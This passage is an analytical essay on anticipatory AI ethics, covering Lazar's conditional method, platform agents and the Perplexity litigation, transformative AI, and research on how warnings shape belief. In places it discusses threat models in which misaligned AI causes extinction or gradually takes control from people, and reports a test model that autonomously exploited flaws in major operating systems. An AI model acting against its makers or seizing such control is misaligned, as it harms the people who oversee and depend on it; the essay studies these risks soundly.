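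Now suppose that five companies have systems with the same fault and decide independently. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the chance that at least one releases its system is about 0.67. The probability of extinction rises to about 2%, although no company has become less careful. In reality it would probably rise further, because a company that sees a rival release its system is under pressure to follow, as Dafoe's account predicts. A law that raised each company's chance of holding back to 95% would reduce the probability of extinction to about 0.7%.

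The determinist version amounts to assuming that the AI will certainly get access and that nobody can stop it. With the other figures unchanged, the risk is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5%. The difference between this and 2% comes from leaving society out, and it is also the part of the risk that laws, company rules and better defences could reduce. Someone who rejected determinism completely would still have reason to worry about a 2% chance of extinction.

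The real figures are unknown. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes one from 2024 arguing that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, subtitled "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". This is a serious objection to anyone who presents 2% as a finding. A determinist guess is also still a determinist guess after a forecaster puts a number on it. The calculation is useful mainly because she has to state what she assumes about companies and governments, so that somebody who knows more about them can disagree.

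In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. The comparison supports more research, as they intend, but it justifies little calm in the meantime, since nobody suggested ignoring the asteroid until the measurements were complete. Further measurement also can't determine whether a company will release a faulty system, because its managers have not decided yet.

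### Limits inferred from an architecture

Sceptics about AI can make the same kind of inference as the people they criticise. Lazar thinks it was plausible, before 2024, to argue that language models could never become very good at reasoning, and gives two grounds for the argument. First, a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does the same amount of computation for each. A word that decided the whole answer therefore got no more computation than a choice between "a" and "the". Second, the model based each new word on the ones it had already written, so after a mistake it tended to build on the error instead of going back to correct it.

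Both observations were correct, but the conclusion was wrong. Developers trained models to write out long reasoning before answering, which lets a model use more words on a hard step, abandon an approach that fails and try again. These "reasoning models" still produce one token at a time. The sceptics had not allowed for what engineers would do with the architecture, just as a determinist about elections describes deepfakes accurately but does not allow for how voters would respond. Lazar adds that the new method need not bring unlimited returns, and inferring unlimited progress from it would repeat the error.

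The sceptic's inference is about what a system can do. It becomes technological determinism only if she also concludes that AI will therefore not matter much to society. That conclusion would be doubtful even if she were right about the system's limits. Epic's program disrupted hospitals because it worked badly, and the chatbots that people befriended did not have to reason well to affect their users.

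Narayanan and Kapoor also predict limits, but they base their predictions on the world rather than on how the models work. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, elections involve so much chance that good human forecasters are already close to the best possible result. They could be wrong about how close, but better models would not by themselves refute them. Anyone can test the forecasting prediction by giving AI and human forecasters the same questions.

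## The defence: conditional analysis of foreseeable systems

In his 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar agrees with the critics that people are mostly bad at predicting complex social events and that few futurists hold themselves accountable for their old forecasts. But he thinks ethicists can't avoid looking ahead, for much the same reason that people usually draw from Collingridge's dilemma, and that the useful question is how to do it better.

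Lazar replies that ethicists should ask what dangers and opportunities would arise if AI systems much like today's gained certain abilities in a society much like today's, instead of predicting how society will turn out overall. The answer depends on the society as well as the AI systems, so the approach isn't determinist in the strict sense. He also says that such conditional projections cannot plausibly contribute to hype, but that is a claim about how readers react, so it needs evidence about them.

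### Four conditions

Lazar lists four conditions that make anticipation especially worthwhile: progress is fast, discoveries may be used across society soon after they are made, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some means of influencing those outcomes in advance. Fast progress and quick deployment leave less time to learn from mistakes, and a wide range of outcomes makes mistakes more serious. Foresight would have no practical use if people couldn't influence the outcomes.

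The condition about influence partly explains how someone could agree with Nordmann about nanotechnology and with Lazar about AI. Lazar thinks ethicists have little power over nanotechnology, human cloning or medicine beyond advising on whether scientists should go ahead. They cannot adjust a drug's side effects to suit human values, whereas the designers of an AI system can adjust how it behaves.

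AI progress is clearly fast. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow skills. A program could beat anyone at chess but would fail if the board changed slightly. Four years later, *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) described agents that pursue complex tasks over long periods with little guidance. It reported no sign of a slowdown. When the gains from larger initial training seemed to be shrinking, developers found further gains in later training and in letting models compute for longer before answering. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models also suggests fast progress.

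Lazar admits that quick deployment is contentious, given Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion, but there is some historical precedent for it. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, Facebook could deploy new conference research on predicting clicks to 700 million users within months. Many start-ups have also built products that will work properly only when somebody releases a good enough model. *The Ethics of Generative AI* cites evidence that generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did.

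Anthropic foresaw the harm Claude Mythos could do and deliberately lengthened the gap by withholding it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recount that in tests an early version, Mythos Preview, found and exploited serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, almost always without human help after the first instruction. The delay is consistent with Lazar's condition, which requires only that the gap could be short.

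The possible outcomes also vary widely. Lazar cites forecasts that even fairly ordinary AI could increase the world's growth rate tenfold, change whether people work at all, or give cyberattackers a decisive advantage over defenders. The growth claim is still only a forecast, but the cyberattack scenario looks much less remote after Mythos Preview and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. Defenders can, however, use the same abilities to find and repair flaws.

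The means of influence are weaker than Lazar suggests. He points out that whoever releases capable agents will build in safeguards based on what they expect the agents to do. He also credits early warnings about algorithmic discrimination with limiting the harm it did. But in 2026 he and Howells-Whitaker called language models "deeply inconstant" in moral matters. The models can analyse a moral problem well, but nobody yet knows how to make them reliably act on the analysis. A few companies also hold most of the controls, so an ethicist outside them has to persuade someone else to act.

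Any influence people have may not last. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that early choices about training data, or about whether to publish a model's inner workings, can have lasting effects on later systems. He compares these choices to the choice of railway gauge. A British law of 1846 settled a dispute over track width, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. If AI develops in a similar way, ethicists who wait for better evidence may get it only after others have made the important choices.

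### The technological horizon

Lazar calls the limit of responsible speculation the technological horizon. The possible worlds within it are those that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and about present social, political and economic structures. How likely a future is, or how far away, doesn't determine whether it is within the horizon.

Both parts of the definition limit error. An ethicist who lets society vary freely has to invent a whole society as well as a machine. If she imagines any AI she likes, few rules constrain her, and she has almost no way to act on her conclusions except to call for an end to all AI research, because engineers cannot adjust an imaginary system.

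Lazar's main example is the language model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. In 2025 he described several possible futures for these agents. They might stall for years, because an impressive demonstration is much easier to make than a reliable product. They might learn to do nearly everything a competent person does with a computer, or far surpass human abilities. Lazar did not have to say which was most likely, because an ethicist can study the effects of each. By 2026 he and Howells-Whitaker thought agents had become reliably functional, so an ethicist who had prepared only for the stall would have prepared for the wrong future.

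Within the horizon, the ethicist looks for affordances, properties of a technology that make some outcomes more or less likely without necessitating them. Lazar takes the idea from science and technology studies. In the notation of probability, the claim that a feature F favours a harm H in a social setting S is

P(H | F, S) > P(H | not F, S).

Suppose, with invented figures, that without AI agents there is a 20% chance that three companies will control most online shopping in ten years, and that with agents the chance is 35%. Agents then make concentration more likely, even though it will probably not happen. A determinist would say that agents lead to concentration whatever the circumstances, whereas Lazar's ethicist expects the figures to change if, say, lawmakers force shopping sites to admit agents from other companies.

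Conditional analysis is an improvement on prophecy, but it makes some claims too easy. Almost any feature of a technology makes some bad outcome slightly more likely, so a list of hazards is worth little unless the ethicist explains how each would come about and roughly how much more likely the feature makes it. Lazar deliberately leaves out the overall judgement of hazards against benefits, which is sensible for a philosopher, but a regulator eventually has to make it.

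### Agents in an economy of platforms

Lazar's worked example concerns agents and platform companies, the businesses through which people find what they look for online. He observes that agents will greatly extend what their users can do and will enter an economy where a few platforms already have considerable power over users. He infers that agents will tend to concentrate that power further.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, make the argument at greater length. They expect agents controlled by platform companies to deepen surveillance, make it harder for users to leave and further entrench dominant companies. If a woman asks a shop's own agent to buy running shoes, for example, it can steer her towards the pair that earns the shop most, and it learns which pairs she rejected. Once it also manages her calendar and messages, switching to another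 agent means starting again with one that knows nothing about her.

The argument is that a certain kind of agent would make a certain harm more likely in the present economy. It leaves open whether agents will become that capable, how large the effect would be and whether people will prevent it. Lazar says he isn't predicting a world of platform agents. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want developers to build "agent advocates" instead, which users would control and which would have no obligations to a platform. The same underlying technology could support either kind.

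The hazard soon came before a court when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser assistant from shopping on Amazon for users. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling. In March 2026 a judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken anti-hacking laws and ordered it to keep its agents off Amazon's systems.

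In August a federal appeals court lifted the order. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges reasoned that when a user gives the assistant a task, the user is the one who gains access to Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes their view that a ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published Lazar's essay, had joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. In September the court left its ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

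The dispute suits Lazar's method well. Someone who had studied the incentives might have expected a dominant platform to try to exclude an outside agent, and one did. But nobody could have predicted from the design of agents how judges would interpret an anti-hacking law. Advocacy groups also intervened while the market was still young.

The reversal is a smaller victory for users than it looks. Perplexity's assistant sends screenshots from the user's device to the company's servers and gets its instructions from there, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar warned about agents controlled by tech giants and by their challengers, so a win for Perplexity may only let users choose which company monitors their shopping.

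The ruling may not last either. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings. The court also relied on the assistant's need for direction from its user, and judges might rule differently on an agent that shops on its own initiative.

The method can also identify opportunities. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar 2025) describes progress in computing as "Janus-faced" for democracy, because networked computers help citizens learn and communicate but also give governments some of the most sophisticated tools of coercion ever made. Lazar thinks academics neglect the good possibilities. He says peer reviewers often accept a speculative warning but are harder on a speculative proposal for something useful to build.

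### Is transformative AI within the horizon?

Transformative AI is the hard case. Lazar's examples include an agent that can fill a whole job and perhaps set its own goals, and AI that radically speeds up science. He compares predicting what that would lead to with predicting what someone would do with infinite wishes from a genie.

He agrees that looking beyond the horizon is probably a bad strategy in general. Logic and the laws of nature may be the only rules that still apply there, and speculation is unlikely to recommend any particular action. It is usually better to gather evidence first, and once the evidence is available, the speculation is largely redundant even if it was right. However, he suspects that transformative AI is not beyond the horizon.

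Lazar asks whether transformative AI will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when developers build it. He answers yes to both. He sees a non-trivial chance of transformative AI within a decade, probably from the companies that lead the field now, and he thinks the world is fairly stable at the large scale despite the turmoil of 2025. Ethicists could therefore prepare something like standard operating procedures that people could adapt at short notice.

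Lazar expects transformative AI to resemble present systems at least as much as R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, resembles GPT-2. The example is awkward for his argument because a shared architecture is weak evidence about capabilities. Someone who understood GPT-2's architecture perfectly in 2019 would have struggled to predict a model that reasons through hard problems. Lazar's own account of how reasoning models overcame supposed limits supports the same conclusion.

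He has a good answer, which is that the ethicist doesn't need to know which capabilities will arrive, because she can ask what would follow from several different sets of them, as he did with agents. A shared architecture still helps her, because it suggests where engineers could intervene and which facts about software, such as how easy it is to copy, will probably still hold.

*Artificial Persons* complicates Lazar's answer about similarity. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect further progress without a change in basic architecture, but they doubt that a language model alone could ever be a person, and think developers would have to build artificial persons deliberately. They also say that recent advances "urge caution in *any* claim" about what even near-future systems will or won't be able to do. If that is right, we may not be able to foresee as far ahead as Lazar's essay assumes.

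Lazar concludes that if the answers to his questions are no, anticipatory ethics for transformative AI is neither feasible nor urgent. Only the conclusion about feasibility follows. Unfamiliar systems in an unsettled world would be harder to study, but they could arrive just as soon and do just as much damage. General preparations, such as building the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would then matter more.

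### Three methods for transformative AI

The most cautious method Lazar proposes is to examine someone else's vision of the future. Several companies say they want to build superintelligence that is "safe" or "aligned". Lazar replies that a superintelligence could be both and still damage democracy by taking over decisions that citizens used to make together. People who rely on it to solve their problems may also lose the ability to do so themselves. A company that has not considered how the public would control such a system is therefore putting democratic freedom at risk now, whether or not it ever builds one.

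Nordmann recommended something very similar when he told ethicists to ask why anyone should accept a technological promise. The method requires little forecasting, but Lazar admits that it is limited. Ethicists can use it to find faults in futures that companies have described, but the worst problems may be in futures that nobody wants to advertise.

#### Finding the assumptions that would fail

A bolder method is to ask which assumptions behind present institutions and theories would stop being true. Lazar compares the result to a specification sheet for later philosophers. Most moral and political theories assume that persons are roughly equal in their abilities, can hurt one another and need one another. AI could undermine these assumptions, either by creating new kinds of persons or by greatly changing what some humans can do.

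Howells-Whitaker and Lazar apply this method to the theory of John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what principles of justice free and equal citizens could all accept. Rawls counted someone as a full member of society if she has a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue her own idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires feelings, so an AI without feelings could in principle qualify, though they do not think present systems do.

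They then ask what would happen to the rest of Rawls's theory. He thought people have reason to accept rules of justice because resources are limited and nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else. An artificial person might copy itself easily and last indefinitely. It might be able to cooperate with humans but have no need to.

"One person, one vote" would also be hard to apply. Suppose an artificial person makes 999 copies of itself the day before an election and merges them again the day after. If each copy counts as a person, together they get 1,000 votes. If they all count as one, the rule may be unfair to copies that have since come to disagree. This problem has never come up with human voters, because each has a single body.

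The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that any principle that depends on facts rests on a deeper one that does not depend on those facts. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use this to explain how political philosophy could survive. A voting rule may fail, but the conviction that citizens should have an equal say may still help people find a better rule. I think this kind of work is the best part of Lazar's program, insofar as it does not require a picture of society decades from now.

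 It only needs the fact that people can copy software, which is already true.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) tests the assumption that humans and AI would need each other. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mutually beneficial relationship lasts only as long as humans are better off than they were before AI.
2. They are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or it is sufficiently aligned with them.
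3. As AI becomes more capable, humans lose that leverage.
4. So the relationship comes to depend on alignment, which lasts only while somebody reliably sanctions misaligned versions of the AI.

Leverage here means that the AI needs something humans supply, or that humans can impose losses on it if bargaining fails. The premise about losing leverage could rest on technological determinism. Getting smarter does not by itself end an AI's dependence on people to run its power stations. People or machines would first have to automate the stations, and governments could forbid that. The argument is still useful because it identifies the kind of dependence that a government might want to preserve.

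#### Building theory for the changed world

Lazar's most ambitious method is to work out a moral or political theory for a society that already has transformative AI. He thinks it is better to explain step by step how AI would change present institutions than to imagine society ten years later. Critics can check the steps in such an explanation.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, shows how hard this is. He examines two accounts of gradual catastrophe, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose control of the economy, culture and government to AI. Both accounts discuss society at length, but he finds them largely determinist because their feedback loops only make things worse and hardly anyone resists. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the later riots against threshing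 machines.

He is right that a forecast should allow for resistance. But he concedes that the direct effects of those revolts were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolution, and assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold it off. Resistance would change their conclusion only if it succeeded.

### A society that will not stay fixed

No published reply seems to name Lazar's essay, but Jedlička's criticism applies to it too. The method holds society roughly fixed, and transformative AI by definition changes nearly every part of society. Lazar concedes that, for transformative AI, varying only the technology and holding everything else constant would be the greater risk.

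Society may even change before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break that people cause by expecting powerful AI. He models it on a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. If workers strike, investors panic or governments seize data centres because they expect transformative AI, the technology will arrive in a different society from the one the ethicist studied.

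The best reply is to treat present society as a starting point and let it change one step at a time. The ethicist asks how the next generation of agents would affect today's companies and courts, then how people would probably respond, and only then what a more capable generation would do. Her confidence should fall with each step. If she is 90% sure of each one, given the ones before it, she should be only about 48% sure of a chain of seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Nordmann used "plausibility squared" to warn about just two such judgements. She should keep the chains short and start again whenever something important changes, such as when the appeals court ruled for Perplexity.

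### A blurred and moving edge

Nobody can say exactly where the horizon of foreseeable systems is. Lazar acknowledges in a note that the answers to his questions come in degrees, but he still tends to write as if transformative AI must be on one side or the other.

De Jong proposes a more flexible scheme, which matches kinds of ethical work to a nine-level scale that NASA developed to measure how close a technology is to use. At levels one to three, when researchers are still establishing that something is possible, ethicists should mostly study concepts and the visions people have of the technology. They can begin to study consequences as prototypes appear at levels four to six, and can do so in detail from level seven. On her account, quantum computing was still at the bottom of the scale in 2025, while quantum sensing was well on its way to use.

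De Jong's scheme supports most of what Lazar does. Shopping agents are already on sale, so he can discuss their effects in detail. Artificial persons do not exist, so he examines companies' visions of them and the concept of a person. The scheme counts against building a whole theory for a transformed society, because that means studying detailed consequences when almost nothing is known. De Jong does allow that a potentially vast impact can justify attention to unlikely outcomes. AI may also move up the scale too quickly for the levels to help much, if a company can turn a research result into a product with a software update.

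It is reasonable for the horizon of foreseeable systems to move as people learn more, but ethicists can also use that movement to excuse a scenario that goes wrong. They could prevent this by dating each scenario and stating which abilities and institutions it assumes, so that readers can tell when it no longer applies.

### Who sets the horizon

Somebody has to judge which futures are foreseeable, and people who expect transformative AI are likely to include it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) presents the dispute over whether human-level AI would transform society as mainly a philosophical disagreement about the history of technological change, one that knowing how the systems work does not settle. The paper puts a heavy burden of argument on those who expect a transformation, notes that their belief drives companies to race, and calls for a wider idea of who counts as an expert.

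Lazar's second question supports that call, because engineers have no special knowledge of whether the world will look much the same when transformative AI arrives, and historians and political scientists may know more. De Jong adds that ethicists should ask who shapes a vision of the future and who will have to live with the results. Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a six-month visiting research post at Google in 2025, for one day a week. This tie is no evidence against his argument, and he has argued publicly against agents controlled by companies like Google, but readers may reasonably want people without such ties to help choose the scenarios.

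The conditional form of his method makes this easier, because people can study a scenario together without agreeing on how likely it is. Kapoor, who thinks AI is a normal technology, wrote the paper on platform agents with Lazar, who suspects transformative AI is foreseeable. They could agree about the hazard because it arises on either view. There is less common ground on artificial persons or superintelligence, and a sceptic who accepts every conditional claim in the argument can still think the time would be better spent on something else.

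## What warnings about future AI do to belief, investment and attention

Lazar and Nordmann disagree about how readers respond to conditional claims about the future. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Lazar says that conditional projections "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype", presumably because working out what a capability would lead to is different from predicting that anyone will achieve it. Nordmann thinks unlikely futures gain credence through conditionals, because people tend to drop the "if".

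Lazar is right as a matter of logic. Suppose an ethicist sees a 5% chance that AI agents will be able to run whole firms within ten years, and a 60% chance that, if they can, most office workers in her city will lose their jobs. The chance of job losses by this path is then 3% (0.05 × 0.60). But her paper is almost entirely about the 60%, because that is what she studied. A reader who remembers only the 60% overestimates the danger from this path twentyfold.

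A reader who remembers the "if" can still go wrong. After thirty pages about firms run by agents, he may find such firms more plausible and raise their probability from 5% to 15%, which raises the chance of job losses from 3% to 9%. The ethicist can keep readers from forgetting the "if" by printing the 3% in her abstract, but that doesn't prevent this second mistake, because the reader has changed the estimate from which the 3% was calculated. Changing it is a mistake only if the paper gave him no good reason to do so.

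Nordmann gives examples of both. Moor and Weckert, writing about nanotechnology, suggested with many qualifications that someone might in theory tap a person's brain activity without her knowledge. At a conference in November 2006, legal and data protection experts discussed much the same possibility with far fewer qualifications. A journalist assured Guardian readers that a forecast of routine brain implants within 30 years was "anything but" far-fetched. She had not asked any brain scientists, and her evidence was the fierce debate that such scenarios had prompted.

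Nordmann picked these examples himself, and they show how people write about the future, not what their readers come to believe. Psychologists have studied the effect on readers' beliefs since the 1970s.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated the candidate it had imagined winning as more likely to win than the other group did, though neither had learned anything new about the election. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) report that merely specifying an outcome makes people think it more likely, and that the bias is particularly strong when they first have to imagine or explain the outcome. In later experiments, people who imagined committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease afterwards thought these things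 more likely to happen to them.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, a 1991 review, proposes that people imagine or explain a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it fits what they know. If so, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Conditional analysis is such a task. Lazar, for example, asks his readers to suppose that agents can use a computer as well as a competent person can, and to work out the effects.

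Repetition seems to strengthen the effect, at least for events that stir people's emotions. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, asked 30 students at Boston University to list people, places and objects they knew, then combined the items at random. The students had 12.5 seconds per combination, such as a friend, a ballpark and a phone, to imagine a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounter that might happen within five years. The next day they imagined half of their 90 events three more times. After a break they went through all 90 again and rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5.

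The students gave unpleasant events they had imagined once that day an average plausibility score of 2.27, and those they had imagined four times 2.77. For pleasant events the scores were 2.47 and 2.81. For neutral events they were 2.66 and 2.79, a difference small enough to be chance. The students at first found the emotional events less plausible than the neutral ones, but after four rounds they saw no difference. Plausibility rose most among students who came to find the events more arousing, more detailed and easier to imagine.

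This finding counts more against vivid stories about the end of the world than against a dry analysis of shopping agents. But the participants were 30 students who imagined meeting their friends, so the result may not hold for people reading an essay on AI. The students also rated plausibility, and a person can come to find an event more plausible without thinking it probable.

Carroll's experiment also suggests that describing several incompatible futures could protect readers. Each participant imagined a single winner, whereas Lazar describes several such futures for agents, including one in which they stall for years. If imagining each future raises belief in it, someone who imagines all of them may end up with roughly the beliefs she started with, though Carroll did not test this. Ethicists would also need to describe the stall in as much detail as the takeover, and a product that keeps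 failing is hard to describe vividly.

#### Hypothetical questions

Asking a hypothetical question can create the same problem as telling a story. Fitzsimons and Shiv (2001), in *Nonconscious and Contaminative Effects of Hypothetical Questions on Subsequent Decision Making*, found that purely hypothetical questions substantially affected what people did next. The effect was stronger the more people thought about the question, mainly when the information in it was relevant to their decision.

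The best-known use of this is the push poll, in which a campaigner spreads a rumour by pretending to ask for an opinion. Stanford GSB's *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* (2011) describes one from 2000, which asked voters in South Carolina whether they would support John McCain if they learned that he had fathered an illegitimate child. Shiv points out that a person who phrases an accusation as a hypothetical question can avoid defending it by replying that she never said it was true. Lazar's defence of conditional projections is uncomfortably close to that reply, although an ethicist, unlike a push pollster, presumably doesn't want people to forget the "if".

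It is less clear whether warning people helps. In a later experiment, Shiv and his colleagues asked potential jurors how they would react if they learned that the defendant belonged to a gang, and told them not to draw conclusions about the case from the question. According to Stanford GSB, jurors who saw the question gave more guilty verdicts and harsher sentences. But Medical News Today reports that jurors who had received the instruction corrected for the question, found the defendant guilty less often and recommended shorter sentences. The researchers list awareness among the factors that weaken the effect, which fits Medical News Today's account better.

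People also tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In three preregistered experiments reported in *“Questioning” the truth effect*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that turning largely unfamiliar claims into questions reduced the effect of repetition but did not eliminate it. So a headline that asks whether AI will end democracy is probably better than one that asserts it, but it can still leave readers more inclined to believe the claim.

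#### What an ethicist can do about it

Lazar's "cannot plausibly" is therefore too strong. A conditional claim can make readers more likely to believe its "if" clause, and even careful readers may be affected, since thinking harder about a hypothetical question sometimes strengthens its influence. He could reply that an ethicist is responsible for what she writes and not for how people misread it. But anticipatory ethics is meant to influence what other people do, so she can hardly ignore a misreading she could have predicted.

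Nordmann's claim also needs qualifying, because a rise in belief is not hype if the evidence supports it. Someone who had never thought about powerful AI and now considers it somewhat more likely may simply be better informed. None of these experiments involved AI or tracked investment.

The obvious remedy is for the ethicist to say how likely she thinks the "if" is and to put the combined probability next to the conditional. Lazar's method lets her leave this out, so she doesn't have to make a guess for which she may have no basis. But her readers will make their own guess, and it will probably be higher than it would have been before they read her work.

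### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics also claim that talk of future AI draws attention away from present harms, an idea called the distraction hypothesis. People on both sides have mostly asserted or denied it in a single sentence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Lazar calls the complaint "wrong on every level", but then says that whether advocating for one issue detracts from another is an empirical question that nobody can settle in advance. His second remark is the better one, and it means he can't dismiss the complaint without evidence.

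Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into an argument that people can check. They drew on the 2023 editorial in Nature, remarks by Timnit Gebru, and a blog post by David Thorstad, who says that politicians also use talk of extinction to divert attention from their failure to deal with present problems. The argument runs:

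1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of today's AI.
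3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone.

#### Investment

The effect on investment matters most to the charge of hype. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues say there is "no evidence" that talk of existential risk increased hype or investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investors, and the faster development then made people worry. They add that more investment need not distract from present harms, because some of the money could pay for work on those harms.

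Their explanation is the more likely one, but they do not describe looking for evidence against it. The causes are also hard to separate, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and the open letter calling for a pause appeared eight days later. Someone who bought shares in a chip maker that April could have been responding to either.

A researcher could try to separate them by finding days on which a prominent warning appeared and no new product did, and checking whether the shares of AI companies rose more than the market. This would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares in 2023. She might learn more by showing investors the same pitch with and without an independent academic's warning about the product's power, and comparing how much they would invest. Until someone has evidence of this kind, Nature's statement that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages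 investment and the denial of that statement are both reasonable guesses about how investors think.

#### Executives, companies and legislators

Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent in debates on AI policy, but doubt that talk of extinction made them so. Many academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Executives have dominated policy discussions in many industries, including tobacco and energy, usually while playing down the risks. Executives can therefore become influential without talk of extinction, but such talk may still have given AI executives extra influence, as Kayser-Bril suspects.

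On the third effect, the paper gives two examples of companies that did not change the subject to the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If OpenAI tried to suppress talk of risks in general, it was not using future risks as a distraction. However, Google was responding to a public embarrassment, and a company's handling of a scandal is weak evidence of what it tells legislators in private.

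The evidence on policymakers is better. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and other present problems. He vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller models that might be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in the same year as the statement on extinction, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. So talk of extinction did not stop either government from addressing present harms. A veto is an imperfect measure of attention, though, because California's legislators had already spent time on the bill Newsom rejected.

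Swoboda and colleagues then question whether these effects would amount to distraction even if they were real, because attention is not always zero-sum and a rule against present harms may also reduce future ones. They concede some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to focus on cleaning training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this would achieve little.

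The reconstruction makes the critics' task look harder than it is, because its first premise requires all four effects when critics need to show only one. If legislators abandoned a bill on hiring software so they could work on extinction risk, that would be a distraction whatever investors and executives were doing.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter calling for a pause and has an interest in showing that such warnings do no harm. Most of his co-authors work at universities. The connection matters more for the paper's choice of examples than for its reasoning, which readers can check. A critic would have chosen other examples.

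### Three experiments with headlines

In the most direct test, two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

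Participants in the three treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then judged several possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each one. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might combine two judgments, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions.

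The table shows how the headlines about existential risk affected people's answers. A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If they tested them all at that level, they could expect three or four to pass by chance even if none were true, so the p-values here are adjusted for this.

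| What people judged | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
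| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
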